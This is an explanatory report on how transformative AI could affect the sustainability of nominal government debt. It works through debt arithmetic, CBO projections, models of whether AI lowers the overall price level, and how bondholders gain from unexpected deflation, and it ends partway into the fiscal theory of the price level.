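# Transformative AI, falling prices and the sustainability of nominal public debt

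## The terms and arithmetic of government debt

Public debt is money that a government has borrowed and not yet repaid. Most rich countries owe about a year's national output or more, and the burden is growing. Transformative AI means AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work, with effects on growth comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. People who expect such a technology disagree about whether it would make the debt burden lighter or heavier. Some think it would rescue public finances by making economies grow much faster. Others think it would ruin them because prices would fall while the debts stayed the same size.

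The American economist Dean Baker argued in *The AI Bubble and Government Debt* (2026) that if AI is about to transform the economy, nobody should worry about the debt. The Irish economist David McWilliams was more pessimistic in *The first victim of AI is the economy. Welcome to the 2030s* (2026), predicting an era of "mass deflation" and asking how people will repay their debts if prices fall across the board. According to Pringle's *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the ‘insanely high’* (2025), Musk told a podcast both that only AI and robotics can solve the US debt crisis and that they would probably bring "significant deflation", since output would grow faster than the supply of money.

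Whether cheaper production would lower prices in general is a separate dispute. The hope and the fear depend on the same arithmetic, which uses only a few terms.

### What governments owe, and how economists measure it

Governments borrow mainly by selling bonds, which are promises to pay interest each year and return the principal on a set date. Most of this debt is nominal, meaning that the interest and principal are fixed sums of money that do not change with prices. A $1,000 bond at 4 percent pays $40 a year whether prices double or halve. Inflation therefore reduces the purchasing power of what the lender gets back, and deflation, a sustained fall in the general price level, increases it. A fall in the price of computers alone is a change in a relative price, the price of one good measured against others, and can happen while prices overall are rising. Some governments also sell bonds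 whose payments follow a price index, but in most rich countries these are a minority of the debt.

Economists compare a government's debt with the size of its economy using the debt ratio, which is government debt divided by one year's nominal gross domestic product (GDP). Nominal GDP is the money value of a year's output, so it rises when a country produces more or when the same output sells for more. An extra dollar of nominal GDP has the same effect on the ratio whether it comes from higher output or higher prices.

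US government debt is reported either as debt held by the public or as gross debt, which also includes what the Treasury owes to other parts of the government, such as the Social Security trust funds. Ma (2026), in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*, put gross debt at $40 trillion, roughly 125 percent of GDP, and debt held by the public at 100 percent. Budget analysts mostly use debt held by the public.

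The primary balance is government revenue minus all spending other than interest. It separates current policy from the cost of past borrowing. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, expects a federal deficit of 5.8 percent of GDP in 2026. The primary deficit accounts for 2.6 points of that, and interest accounts for the rest.

Most central banks in rich countries have an inflation target, a rate of price increase they aim for, usually 2 percent a year. Lenders take this target into account when they buy bonds. A lender who accepts 4 percent interest and expects 2 percent inflation is counting on a real return, meaning the return after inflation, of about 2 percent.

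### The debt equation

Suppose a government owes 1,000 and the economy's output is worth 1,000. Over the year interest at 4 percent takes the debt to 1,040. If the country produces 2 percent more and prices rise by 2 percent, nominal GDP reaches 1,040.4. The debt has grown, the economy has grown by almost exactly as much, and the ratio is still 100 percent. Any primary surplus would reduce it, and any primary deficit would add to it. In general:

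**next year's ratio = this year's ratio × (1 + i) / ((1 + g)(1 + π)) − primary balance**

Here i is the average interest rate on all outstanding debt, g is the growth rate of real output, and π is inflation in the prices of everything the country produces. The average interest rate moves more slowly than the rate on new bonds because old bonds keep their rates until they mature. This measure of inflation can differ a little from the consumer price inflation that central banks target. The primary balance is a percentage of next year's GDP. A deficit is a negative balance, so subtracting it raises the ratio.

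The equation closely matches CBO's budget figures. In CBO's *By the Numbers* (2026), publicly held debt was 99.4 percent of GDP in 2025. For 2026, projected interest is about 3.4 percent of that debt, and nominal GDP grows by about 5.1 percent. Multiplying 99.4 by 1.034 and dividing by 1.051 gives 97.8. Adding the primary deficit of 2.6 percent of GDP gives 100.4, compared with CBO's figure of 100.6. Rounding can account for the difference, as can borrowing not counted in the deficit, such as money for student loans.

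Economists often summarize this as the interest-growth gap, r − g, which is the interest rate on government debt minus the growth rate of GDP. When the gap is positive, the debt-to-GDP ratio rises unless the government runs a primary surplus. The two rates must be either both nominal or both real. Much of the optimism about AI and debt comes from comparing a nominal interest rate with real growth. For example, a nominal interest rate of 4 percent is lower than real growth of 6 percent, but if prices are falling by 2 percent a year, the real interest rate is 6.1 percent, slightly above growth.

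### Four combinations of growth and inflation

The table shows the equation's results over ten years, starting from a debt ratio of 100 percent, with a constant interest rate of 4 percent and a primary balance of zero. The last column gives the primary balance that would keep the ratio at 100 percent.

| Real growth | Inflation | Nominal GDP growth | Debt ratio after ten years | Primary balance that holds the ratio at 100 |
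|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 4.0% | about 100% | about zero |
| 6% | 2% | 8.1% | about 68% | deficit of 3.8% of GDP |
| 6% | −2% | 3.9% | about 101% | surplus of 0.1% of GDP |
| 2% | −2% | 0.0% | about 149% | surplus of 4.0% of GDP |

Raising real growth from 2 to 6 percent a year cuts the debt ratio by almost a third if inflation stays at 2 percent, but does not reduce it at all if prices fall by 2 percent a year instead. The ratio responds to growth in money income, which is slightly lower with 6 percent real growth and falling prices than with 2 percent real growth and 2 percent inflation.

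Living standards would still differ greatly between the two economies. After ten years, the one growing at 6 percent produces 79 percent more than at the start, while the one growing at 2 percent produces 22 percent more. But falling prices in the faster-growing economy have also raised the purchasing power of its debt by 81 percent, so the bondholders' claim has grown about as much as the country's output. McWilliams's fear best fits the bottom row, where prices fall, growth stays slow and nominal GDP does not grow at all, while interest keeps adding to the debt.

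Assuming a zero primary balance makes most governments' finances look better than they are. With a primary deficit of 2 percent of GDP every year, close to what CBO projects for the United States, the four results become about 120, 85, 121 and 173.

All four rows also keep the interest rate at 4 percent, which is the weakest assumption in the table. Musk, as Pringle reported his argument, expects that once deflation arrives, "interest rates go to zero" and the debt becomes a smaller problem. The arithmetic supports this if the premise holds. At zero interest, 6 percent growth with prices falling by 2 percent takes the ratio to 68, the same as 6 percent growth with ordinary inflation and 4 percent interest. However, the zero rate would have to apply to the whole debt, including bonds issued years earlier at higher rates. An error in the other direction would matter just as much. If fast growth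 pushed the average rate up to 8 percent, 6 percent growth with 2 percent inflation would leave the ratio at 99. Determining which way rates would move under very fast growth therefore requires evidence from outside the table.

### When debt is sustainable

A government's debt is sustainable if the government can run the primary balances needed to hold the ratio of debt to GDP steady. No particular ratio marks the boundary, and a country at 150 percent whose economy grows faster than its interest rate may be safer than one at 80 percent whose economy grows more slowly than its interest rate. The ratio still matters because the required primary balance equals the ratio times the proportional gap between the interest rate and the growth rate. In the case of slow growth and falling prices, a country at 100 percent needs a primary surplus of 4.0 percent of GDP, and a country at 175 percent needs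 7.1 percent.

What a government "can deliver" is a political judgment. For the United States, moving from the present primary deficit to a primary surplus of 4 percent of GDP would take a shift of 6.6 percent of GDP, more than a third of all the revenue that CBO expects the federal government to collect in 2026. Even the shift needed without any deflation looks hard. *Why the National Debt Matters More Than It Used To*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, estimated that stabilizing the US debt ratio requires cutting primary deficits by an average of 2.6 percent of GDP, or $10.5 trillion over ten years. That estimate assumes Congress extends the temporary tax cuts of 2025 and most of the new tariff revenue disappears. By comparison, all the tax increases in House Democrats' Build Back Better plan came to $2 trillion, adjusted for the size of today's economy.

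Unsustainable debt does not have to end in default. The Center for American Progress saw no risk that the United States would be unable to pay its creditors unless Congress refused to raise the legal debt limit. The danger it described is a spiral, in which lenders ask for higher rates, the higher rates enlarge the debt, and the larger debt worries lenders further. At a conference that Ma covered, CBO director Phillip Swagel said that each extra percentage point on the debt ratio adds about 0.015 percentage points to long-term interest rates. A 74-point rise in the ratio would therefore add about 1.1 points to rates.

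### The American baseline and other rich countries

CBO projects that debt held by the public will rise by 74 percentage points of GDP over the next thirty years. Its baseline, which assumes that tax and spending laws generally stay as they are, puts the debt at 101 percent of GDP in 2026 and 120 percent in 2036, above the previous record of 106 percent in 1946. *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO's Long-Term Outlook*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a group that campaigns for smaller deficits, gives the later projections as 129 percent in 2040 and 175 percent in 2056.

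Most of the rise in the debt ratio comes from primary deficits, which stay near 2 percent of GDP. Over thirty years, they would raise the ratio from 101 to about 161 percent even if the interest rate equaled nominal growth. The rest comes from interest rates that gradually rise above growth. CBO assumes real growth of 1.8 percent a year in the early 2030s and inflation near 2 percent. According to the Center for American Progress, the average interest rate on the debt never exceeds 4.1 percent in CBO's long-term outlook. The baseline is therefore close to the table's case of 2 percent growth and 2 percent inflation, with a primary deficit added.

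The projection may well be too low. Auerbach and Gale (2026), in *An Update on the Federal Budget Outlook*, put the ratio at 211 percent in 2056 if Congress extends the temporary tax cuts and maintains government services. CRFB pointed out that the baseline still counts revenue from a large group of tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down after CBO finished its figures. Interest rates have also been higher than CBO forecast. The Senate Budget Committee's *CBO Issues Scary As Hell New Debt Projections That Will Profoundly Impact* (2026), a press release from the committee's Democrats, drew on a CBO analysis in which debt reaches 222 percent of GDP in 2056 if rates climb to one percentage point above the baseline. CBO had assumed that ten-year Treasury bonds would yield an average of 4.1 percent in 2026, but the yield was 5.2 percent on the day of the release, September 24. Once (2026),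 in *10-year Treasury yield pushes back above 5%*, reported it above 5 percent again on December 1.

Debt is expected to rise similarly in other rich countries. Reuters' *AI boom will be no free pass for debt-laden major economies* cites estimates from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, that its members' public debt will rise from about 110 percent of output today to roughly 150 percent in 2036. The article does not specify whether this is gross or net debt, so the trend is more comparable with the American figures than the level is.

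Growth alone would have to be very fast to stop the American debt ratio from rising. Ma reported Swagel's rough estimate that, with interest rates of 4 to 5 percent, nominal GDP would need to grow by 7 to 8 percent a year, or 5 to 6 percent in real terms. This is consistent with the debt equation. At 4.5 percent interest and 7.5 percent nominal growth, a country with debt of 100 percent of GDP can run a primary deficit of 2.8 percent of GDP without the ratio rising, just above the current American primary deficit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that 3 percent real growth is enough. With 2 percent inflation and 4 percent interest, that growth would cover a primary deficit of only about 1 percent, so his claim holds only if growth also shrinks the primary deficit. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, put the required real growth at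 3.5 to 4 percent.

Swagel's real growth figure depends on inflation staying near 2 percent. If an AI boom delivered 6 percent real growth while prices fell by 2 percent, output would grow as fast as he requires, but nominal GDP would grow by only about 4 percent, half the rate he requires.

### Modest and transformative growth

Most published forecasts of AI's effect on growth are far below any of these numbers. CBO's baseline already includes a gain from AI of 0.1 percentage point a year in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labor and capital) over the coming decade. The German development bank KfW (2026) listed that figure beside estimates of 0.3 points of annual growth from both the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas and Goldman Sachs. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, tested larger additions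 to productivity growth, of 0.5 and 1 point a year. The Center for American Progress cited a review by the economist Tom Cunningham, who found that most economists forecast between 0.1 and 1.5 points a year and that most AI insiders forecast much more, because they expect more of future systems.

Modest gains like these help a little. In the table's case of 2 percent growth and 2 percent inflation, adding 0.3 percentage points to growth lowers the debt ratio by about three points after ten years, and adding 1.5 points lowers it by between 13 and 14. The help lasts only as long as the faster growth does. The Center for American Progress gave the example of a factory where AI lets five workers make fifteen widgets instead of ten. Output jumps by half, but the next year's growth is back to normal unless the technology improves again. The Center argued that a one-time rise in productivity would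 therefore steady the debt ratio for a while, after which it would start rising again.

Transformative growth means growth of 10 percent a year or more. Industrialization raised growth from a small fraction of a percent a year to a few percent, and a proportional increase from today's 2 percent would bring it to 10 percent or more. An economy doubles in a little over seven years at 10 percent growth, compared with thirty-five years at 2 percent. With inflation at 2 percent, interest at 4 percent and a zero primary balance, 10 percent growth would cut debt from 100 percent of GDP to about 47 percent in a decade. If prices instead fell by 5.5 percent a year, the ratio would stay at about 100 percent.

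## Whether cheaper production lowers the overall price level

AI could make many products far cheaper without causing a general fall in prices. The price level is an average of the prices of everything people buy, including things that AI may not make cheaper, and central banks can push it up by getting people to spend more.

### From lower costs to lower inflation

Suppose AI halves the cost of preparing a tax return. Firms that compete for customers will cut their fees, perhaps after a delay, while a firm with few rivals may keep some of the saving as profit. The consumer price index weights each price by its share of household spending, so if tax returns take 1 percent of spending and their price falls by half, the index falls by 0.5 percent. If customers spend the leftover money on restaurants and rent, those prices tend to rise, but if they save it, total spending falls and the index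 stays lower.

When the central bank expects inflation to fall below its target, it cuts the short-term interest rate that it controls, which makes borrowing cheaper and leads households and firms to spend more. It can also create money to buy bonds. With output growing by 6 percent a year, total spending on that output (nominal GDP) has to grow by about 8 percent to keep inflation at 2 percent.

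Musk's prediction of deflation depends on output growing faster than the money supply. But a central bank with a 2 percent inflation target has a reason to let the money supply grow faster whenever output does. If the central bank succeeds, people still gain from cheaper production because their money incomes rise faster than prices.

### The Baumol effect

Services that are hard to automate become expensive relative to everything else and take a growing share of spending. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who pointed out in the 1960s that a string quartet still takes four musicians to play, while musicians' pay has risen along with everyone else's. Orchestras and nursing homes have to match the wages workers could earn elsewhere, so their prices go up.

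In the table, a household spends $50 on machine-made goods and $50 on human services in the first year, and buys the same quantities every year after that. Goods prices fall by 20 percent a year and service prices rise by 5 percent.

| Year | Cost of goods | Cost of services | Total cost | Change from previous year | Services' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50.0 | $50.0 | $100.0 | | 50% |
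| 1 | $40.0 | $52.5 | $92.5 | −7.5% | 57% |
| 3 | $25.6 | $57.9 | $83.5 | −4.2% | 69% |
| 5 | $16.4 | $63.8 | $80.2 | −1.3% | 80% |
| 8 | $8.4 | $73.9 | $82.3 | +1.8% | 90% |
| 10 | $5.4 | $81.4 | $86.8 | +3.0% | 94% |

The overall price level falls for six years and then starts to rise, even though goods prices are still falling by 20 percent a year. By then goods are too small a share of spending to affect the overall level much.

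The result depends on how much more people buy as goods get cheaper. If the household instead bought enough extra goods to keep spending half its budget on them, the index would fall by 8.3 percent every year. The result also depends on service wages continuing to rise. In Baumol's account, they rise because other industries compete for the same workers, and that competition would weaken if AI took over those industries' jobs.

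In its early years, such a change could be very hard for a central bank to offset. When goods are still half of spending, service prices would have to rise by 24 percent in one year to bring overall inflation to 2 percent. Once goods are a fifth of spending, a rise of 7.5 percent would be enough.

Actual price changes are much smaller but differ in the same direction. In Eurostat's *Annual inflation up to 4.0% in the euro area* (2026), service prices were 3.3 percent higher in October than a year earlier, and prices of industrial goods other than energy were 1.2 percent higher. Services make up 47 percent of the index and these goods 25 percent. With all other price increases the same, prices of these goods would have had to fall about 15 percent over the year to bring euro area inflation from 4.0 percent to zero.

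### When central banks fail to offset the fall

Central banks cannot push interest rates far below zero, because people can hold cash, which pays zero. When prices rise by 2 percent a year, a zero interest rate is a real rate of about minus 2 percent, but when prices fall by 2 percent a year, it is a real rate of about plus 2 percent. Deflation therefore weakens a central bank's main tool when the bank most needs it. The bank can still buy bonds, and the government can still spend more, but it is less certain how much either would help.

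A central bank can also misjudge potential output, the amount an economy can produce without pushing inflation up, because nobody can measure it directly. If officials believe it is growing by 2 percent a year when it is really growing by 6 percent, they may think that 4 percent growth in spending is enough. Prices would then fall by about 2 percent a year. *AI and the global economy*, a 2026 Bank for International Settlements bulletin by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, warned that central banks could make this mistake or the opposite one, overestimating the new supply and letting inflation rise. Lenzu, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, recommended watching firms' costs more closely because the spread of AI makes it harder to tell a temporary boom from a lasting change.

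The central bank would eventually notice the mistake as inflation fell, but when growth is very fast, a slow response can leave the debt ratio much higher. Suppose growth jumps from 2 to 10 percent and spending keeps growing by 4 percent for one more year. Prices fall by 5.5 percent instead of rising by 2 percent, and the debt ratio ends the year about 8 percent higher than if the central bank had hit its target. Returning to 2 percent inflation the next year would not undo that, unless the central bank's target required it to make up for past misses.

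### Automation and sticky wages

AI can also raise prices before it lowers them. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, modeled an economy in which firms complete many tasks, some of which only people can do. As AI advances, capital takes over more of the tasks, and workers' share of national income falls by the same amount. Workers spend everything they earn. Capitalists, the richest 10 percent, own all the capital and save a larger part of their income as they get richer. Money wages change slowly, rising when workers are scarce and falling when there is unemployment.

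At full employment, prices in the model follow a simple rule:

**price level = money wage / (labor share × output per worker)**

The expression in parentheses is the real wage, the quantity of goods that a worker's pay can buy. Higher output per worker raises the real wage and so lowers prices. A smaller labor share has the opposite effects, because firms that can use machines will keep employing everyone only if labor becomes cheaper, and if money wages do not fall, prices have to rise instead.

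Fornaro and Wolf assumed that the labor share falls from 60 to 57 percent, with half of the remaining drop occurring each year. In the first year it falls to 58.5 percent, a proportional decline of 2.5 percent. Firms have not yet built the additional machines, so with the paper's parameter values output per worker rises by only about 0.4 percent. The real wage therefore has to fall by about 2.2 percent. With money wages unchanged, prices rise by about 2.2 percent, unless the central bank prevents this and accepts unemployment instead.

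Over the following years, firms install more capital, and output per worker eventually rises by 10 percent. Real wages end up about 4.5 percent higher than at the start. If money wages stay flat, cheaper production slowly lowers prices during this later period, until they are about 4 percent below where they started.

The slump in the model comes from weak spending. Automation moves income from workers, who spend all of it, to capitalists, who save much of it. If the central bank keeps the real interest rate unchanged, output ends up about 7 percent lower than before, even though the technology could have raised it by 10 percent. Lower interest rates can prevent this, but once the investment boom is over, full employment requires a lower rate than at the start. In a version of the model with low returns on safe bonds, the required rate falls below zero and the central bank cannot reach it.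 Unemployment then lowers nominal wages, and prices follow. Falling prices combined with weak growth would be close to the worst case for public debt.

To prevent such a slump, Fornaro and Wolf suggested subsidizing wages or cutting taxes on labor. Either would hold down inflation by reducing firms' costs and would give workers more to spend. In the model, a tax on capitalists pays for the subsidy, so the subsidy does not add to government debt.

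Fornaro and Wolf called their choice of numbers "highly speculative" and did not predict a slump. They left out the possibility that AI speeds up invention, which could increase investment and spending. Their total gain of 10 percent is also small compared with transformative growth of 10 percent every year. With output per worker growing that fast, the labor share would have to fall from 60 to 23 percent within a decade to keep real wages from rising. The initial rise in prices could therefore be brief under transformative AI, unless machines replaced workers extremely quickly.

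### AI in one part of the economy

Fornaro and Wolf's model has only one sector, but AI will probably affect some industries long before others. *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, a Bank of Canada working paper by Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026), models an economy in which AI changes only one sector, which accounts for 30 percent of spending. It compares augmentation, in which AI makes each worker in the sector 3 percent more productive, with automation, in which machines' share of the sector's tasks rises from 30 to 34 percent. Both would increase the sector's output by the same amount if everyone stayed employed.

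Augmentation and automation both cause unemployment at first, because money wages cannot fall and workers cannot change sectors. With augmentation, firms need fewer workers for the same output, and they do not cut prices enough to raise sales in proportion. Automation removes tasks from workers directly. It also raises every firm's demand for machines at once, and since the supply of machines is fixed in the short run, the cost of using them rises, so prices in the automated sector go up instead of down.

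To get everyone back to work, the central bank has to cut its interest rate by 1.48 percentage points with augmentation and by 3.34 points with automation. With automation, the rate falls from about 4.2 percent to 0.83 percent, so a fairly small change in technology leaves little room for further cuts before it reaches zero. Lower rates also increase spending in the other sector, which is already at full employment, so its prices rise.

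The case for falling prices is clearest in the model when AI makes workers more productive across most of the economy. If the sector where AI augments workers accounts for 70 percent of spending, its falling prices offset the increases elsewhere, and full employment is compatible with zero or slightly negative inflation. When AI automates work instead, full employment brings inflation at every sector size the researchers tried. That result depends on machines being scarce, and Brault and colleagues noted that new investment could relieve the shortage and might allow prices in the automated sector to fall. Letting workers move freely between sectors also greatly reduces the required rate cuts, to 0.44 and 1.05 points.

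### Spending before the gains arrive

Prices can rise before AI has changed productivity. In the simulation in the St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026), households and firms learn that productivity will be much higher in a year. Households spend some of the expected income immediately, and firms begin investing. The economy cannot yet produce more, so inflation rises and the Federal Reserve raises interest rates.

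If the gains arrive on time, the additional output brings inflation back toward 2 percent and the Fed can cut rates. If they do not arrive, spending and investment drop sharply, but inflation stays high because supply never caught up. If the gains arrive but the Fed has kept its rate unchanged throughout, inflation rises more at the start and remains above target afterward.

The simulation assumes that interest rates do not affect productivity, but higher rates might delay investment in AI and so delay the productivity gains. The expected boom was also hard to find in the data when the St. Louis Fed published the simulation. Total factor productivity had grown by an average of 1.11 percent a year since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, slightly less than its historical average of 1.23 percent.

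Ambrosino, Chan and Tenreyro (2026) simulated a 10 percent rise in productivity in a small economy open to trade in *Is higher productivity inflationary or disinflationary?*, a post on a blog for Bank of England staff. They found that the effect on inflation depends on the timing of the gains and the industry they come from. A temporary rise in the productivity of services such as restaurants and hairdressing lowers inflation temporarily. If the improvement is immediate and permanent, people expect higher incomes and spend more, so the fall in inflation is smaller or disappears. If it is permanent but gradual, spending rises before supply does, and inflation goes up.

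The results change when the more productive industries make goods for world markets. World prices largely determine what those industries can charge, so an immediate productivity gain mainly raises wages. Workers spend the higher wages on local services, and inflation rises. A gradual gain strengthens the currency in advance, which makes imports cheaper and lowers inflation. AI could affect both these industries and those that serve the local market, so the model does not give a single forecast.

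Households may not anticipate higher incomes as readily as these models assume. Lane (2026), a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, argued in the speech *AI and monetary policy* that people will learn about AI's effects gradually and may save more if they fear for their jobs. Much of the early inflation would then disappear. Lane still expected upward pressure on prices from the construction of data centers and their demand for energy. In a European Central Bank study Lane cited, gas prices in Europe and Asia rise by about 9 percent if gas supplies all the electricity for AI data centers, but the data centers account for only about 2 percentage points of that increase.

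### Evidence from 2026

So far AI has clearly added to demand, but its effect on supply is hard to see. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) concluded that AI was "moderately heating up today's economy" and that lower inflation from AI was possible but "not yet evident". The five largest investors in AI data centers spent $200 billion in 2024, and forecasts put their spending at almost $1 trillion by 2027, compared with total US private investment of about $5.5 trillion. But housing investment has weakened, and total private investment has stayed at roughly the same share of GDP since 2018, so AI investment has put less upward pressure on prices than its size suggests.

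Some of the goods needed to build AI have become more expensive. Aldasoro and colleagues found that US export prices for goods with high AI content, such as semiconductors, rose markedly over two years while other export prices fell or stayed roughly flat. AI companies had increased their investment much faster than chipmakers had. In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, the St. Louis Fed's president said AI was adding to demand for memory chips and electricity, and to consumer spending by people whose AI shares had gone up. These price increases could reverse once producers expand. They are also changes in relative prices, as falling prices for AI services would be.

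Overall inflation is well above target in both the United States and the euro area. According to Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026), the Fed's preferred measure, the price index for personal consumption, rose by 3.8 percent in the year to October. Excluding food and energy, it rose by 3.3 percent, the most in three years, and investors expected the Fed to raise interest rates in December. The consumer price index rose by 3.7 percent in the year to September (EconoTimes, *US consumer prices rise 0.4% in October from prior month*, 2026). It has no annual figure for October because a government shutdown interrupted data collection in October 2025 (Cameron, *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*, 2026). The index fell by 0.42 percent in June, according to a chart accompanying Brown's *Price pressures persisted in October* (2026),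 but it was rising again by the autumn.

Euro area inflation slowed from 4.0 percent in October to 3.7 percent in November, according to the first estimate reported in Xinhua's *Eurozone inflation falls to 3.7 pct in November* (2026). Energy prices were 18.1 percent higher than a year before, following the outbreak of war in the Middle East. Inflation excluding energy, food, alcohol and tobacco was 2.4 percent, the same as in February before the war.

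Deflation could still come later, because an energy shock can hide downward pressure from AI, and a technology that is still spreading may not yet have had much effect on costs. But the figures show no sign yet of a general fall in prices. US output per hour rose by about 2.2 percent in 2025, which The Next Web (2026) described as more like a recovery from a weak period than a sudden improvement.

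### What broad deflation would require

Many observers expect AI to lower inflation. According to Fornaro and Wolf, Kevin Warsh, President Trump's choice to lead the Federal Reserve, called AI a powerful deflationary force early in 2026. By the start of July, however, he was saying that inflation was still too high. Euronews' *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates* (2026) quoted Hunstad, who expected AI to be "more effective than anything the Fed" could do against inflation. Lower inflation is a much weaker prediction than the "mass deflation" that McWilliams expects. A central bank facing 3.8 percent inflation would welcome productivity gains that lowered it, and could cut interest rates if inflation then fell too far.

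McWilliams and Musk would have a stronger case if AI and robots took over most services as well as the production of goods, because few expensive human services would be left to hold up the price index. If output grew by 25 percent a year, spending would have to grow by 27.5 percent to keep inflation at 2 percent. A central bank can create that much money but cannot guarantee that anyone will spend it. If most income went to owners of capital who saved it, and interest rates were already at zero, the government might have to give money to households or spend it directly. Prices could fall for years if it refused or acted too slowly.

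## How government bonds respond when prices fall unexpectedly

Deflation moves wealth from taxpayers to bondholders only if bondholders did not expect it when they bought their bonds, because investors who expect prices to fall will accept a lower interest rate.

### Expected and unexpected deflation

Lenders who expect 2 percent inflation and ask for 4 percent interest expect a real return of about 2 percent. If they expected prices to fall by 2 percent a year, an interest rate of about zero would give them the same real return. As long as their inflation forecast is right, the government's real cost is the same in both cases.

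Now suppose lenders expect 2 percent inflation and prices fall by 2 percent instead. A one-year bond for $1,000 pays back $1,040. Lenders thought this would buy what $1,020 buys today, but it buys what $1,061 buys today. The payment is worth 4.1 percent more than they expected, and taxpayers bear the cost.

The gap between actual and expected prices grows every year. After six years of falling prices, the price level is 11 percent lower than at the start, but lenders had expected it to be 13 percent higher. A payment due then buys 27 percent more than they expected.

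Whether bondholders gain from deflation depends on what lenders expected when the government sold the bond. If everyone in 2030 can see deflation coming, people who hold thirty-year bonds from 2020 still gain from it. They can collect the gain early by selling, since the market price of old bonds jumps as soon as investors change their forecasts.

Expected deflation also becomes costly when interest rates are close to zero. If lenders expect prices to fall by 4 percent a year, a real return of 2 percent requires an interest rate of about minus 2 percent. But because cash pays zero, the government would have to pay about zero on every new bond, which is a real rate of 4.2 percent. If interest rates start at 4 percent, they can fall far enough to offset deflation of about 2 percent a year, but not much more.

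### How much bondholders would gain

The size of the transfer depends mainly on how long the government has fixed its interest payments. The table uses September 2025 figures from the US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Debt Management*. The last column assumes that the payment comes in the middle of each range, or after 25 years in the bottom row, and that prices fall by 2 percent a year instead of rising by 2 percent.

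| Time until the bond matures | Share of US marketable debt | Unexpected gain in the real value of a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 year | 33% | 2% |
| 1 to 5 years | 35% | 13% |
| 5 to 10 years | 14% | 35% |
| 10 to 20 years | 9% | 82% |
| 20 years or more | 9% | 172% |

If investors come to expect prices to fall by 2 percent a year, the interest rate on new bonds drops from 4 percent to about zero. Each old bond keeps paying 4 percent, so its owner receives an extra 4 cents per dollar for every year the bond has left. The average maturity of US marketable debt is 71 months, or 5.9 years, so the gain is about 24 percent of the debt. Leaving out inflation-protected bonds, which are 7 percent of the debt, reduces the gain to about 22 percent. Since the debt is about as large as a year's GDP, by this simple estimate the total transfer to bondholders is also about 22 percent of GDP.

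British taxpayers would lose more per pound of debt. Ordinary British government bonds had an average of 12.3 years left to maturity in June 2026 and made up 73 percent of the debt, according to the UK Debt Management Office's *Quarterly Review* (2026). The same method gives bondholders a gain of about 36 percent of the debt. The gain would be larger without the index-linked bonds that make up another 24 percent.

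Some of these gains would return to the government. The Federal Reserve holds about a seventh of US marketable debt, judging by figures in the *Treasury Presentation to TBAC* (2026), and over time it passes its profits to the Treasury. The Bank of England held 17 percent of British government bonds in early 2026. Foreign investors held 34 percent, so a large part of the gains on British bonds would go abroad.

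The maturity figures can also be used to estimate how much it would help if interest rates fell to zero, as Musk expects. Even if new American bonds paid nothing from the first day, old ones would still pay interest worth about 16 percent of the original debt over ten years. With 6 percent growth and prices falling by 2 percent a year, a debt ratio of 100 percent would fall to about 80 percent, compared with 68 percent if the whole debt carried a zero rate and 101 percent if the rate stayed at 4 percent. With 2 percent growth and the same deflation, the ratio would rise to about 117 percent, compared with 149 percent at a constant 4 percent rate.

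### Debt deflation

In *The Debt-Deflation Theory of Great Depressions* (1933), the economist Irving Fisher argued that heavy debt and falling prices make each other worse. The process starts when borrowers or lenders become alarmed by the amount of debt. Borrowers sell assets at distressed prices to repay their bank loans. Repaying a bank loan destroys a deposit, and deposits are most of the money people spend, so spending and prices fall. Because firms' debts do not fall with prices, some firms go bankrupt and the others cut output and jobs. People then lose confidence and hoard cash, which lowers prices further. Interest rates on safe loans fall, but real interest rates rise.

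Fisher summed up the result in a paradox: "The more the debtors pay, the more they owe." Suppose borrowers owe $1,000 and repay $100. If their rush to repay lowers prices by 15 percent, the remaining $900 buys what $1,059 bought before. Fisher thought this happened only when debts were very large to begin with. With smaller debts, repayment would reduce the burden and the economy would recover by itself.

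A government that issues its own currency does not have to join such a rush. It can sell new bonds to repay old ones, and its central bank can create money to buy bonds, which adds to deposits instead of destroying them. Fisher suggested measuring a country's debt trouble by the payments due within a year, because those are the hardest to postpone. According to GAO, the US Treasury had to refinance $9.7 trillion in the 2026 fiscal year. Having to do that in a panic would be a disaster for a private borrower. But for a government that can refinance easily, deflation costs least on short-term debt, because its interest rate adjusts soonest.

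Private debt deflation would still damage public finances. Bankruptcies and unemployment reduce tax revenue, and governments often rescue failing banks. A government can also create part of Fisher's paradox for itself by cutting spending during a slump. Suppose a country with debt of 100 percent of GDP cuts spending by 1 percent of GDP, which reduces GDP by 1.5 percent. If the government loses 30 cents of revenue for each dollar of lost GDP, its debt falls by only 0.55 percent of the original GDP, and the debt ratio rises to about 101 percent.

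Fisher expected deflation to do much less harm when it had causes other than debt and the economy carried little debt. Deflation caused by AI would meet the first condition but not the second, because governments and households owe a great deal. If output grew by 6 percent a year while prices fell by 2 percent, money incomes would still rise by about 4 percent a year. The average borrower could then keep up with debt payments, but a worker with a mortgage who lost a job to AI could not.

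### The fiscal theory of the price level

So far the price level has fallen first, leaving the government to find the money. The fiscal theory of the price level reverses this order. Eric Leeper, Christopher Sims and Michael Woodford developed it in the 1990s, and the economist John Cochrane gave the fullest account in *The Fiscal Theory of the Price Level* (2023). It starts from an equation:

**nominal debt / price level = present value of future primary surpluses**

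The left side is the real value of the debt, and the right side is what all future primary surpluses are worth today. Cochrane compared government debt to a company's shares, which are worth what investors expect the company to earn. Bondholders are owed only money, which the government can always create, so the bonds get their real value from the taxes people will have to pay with that money.

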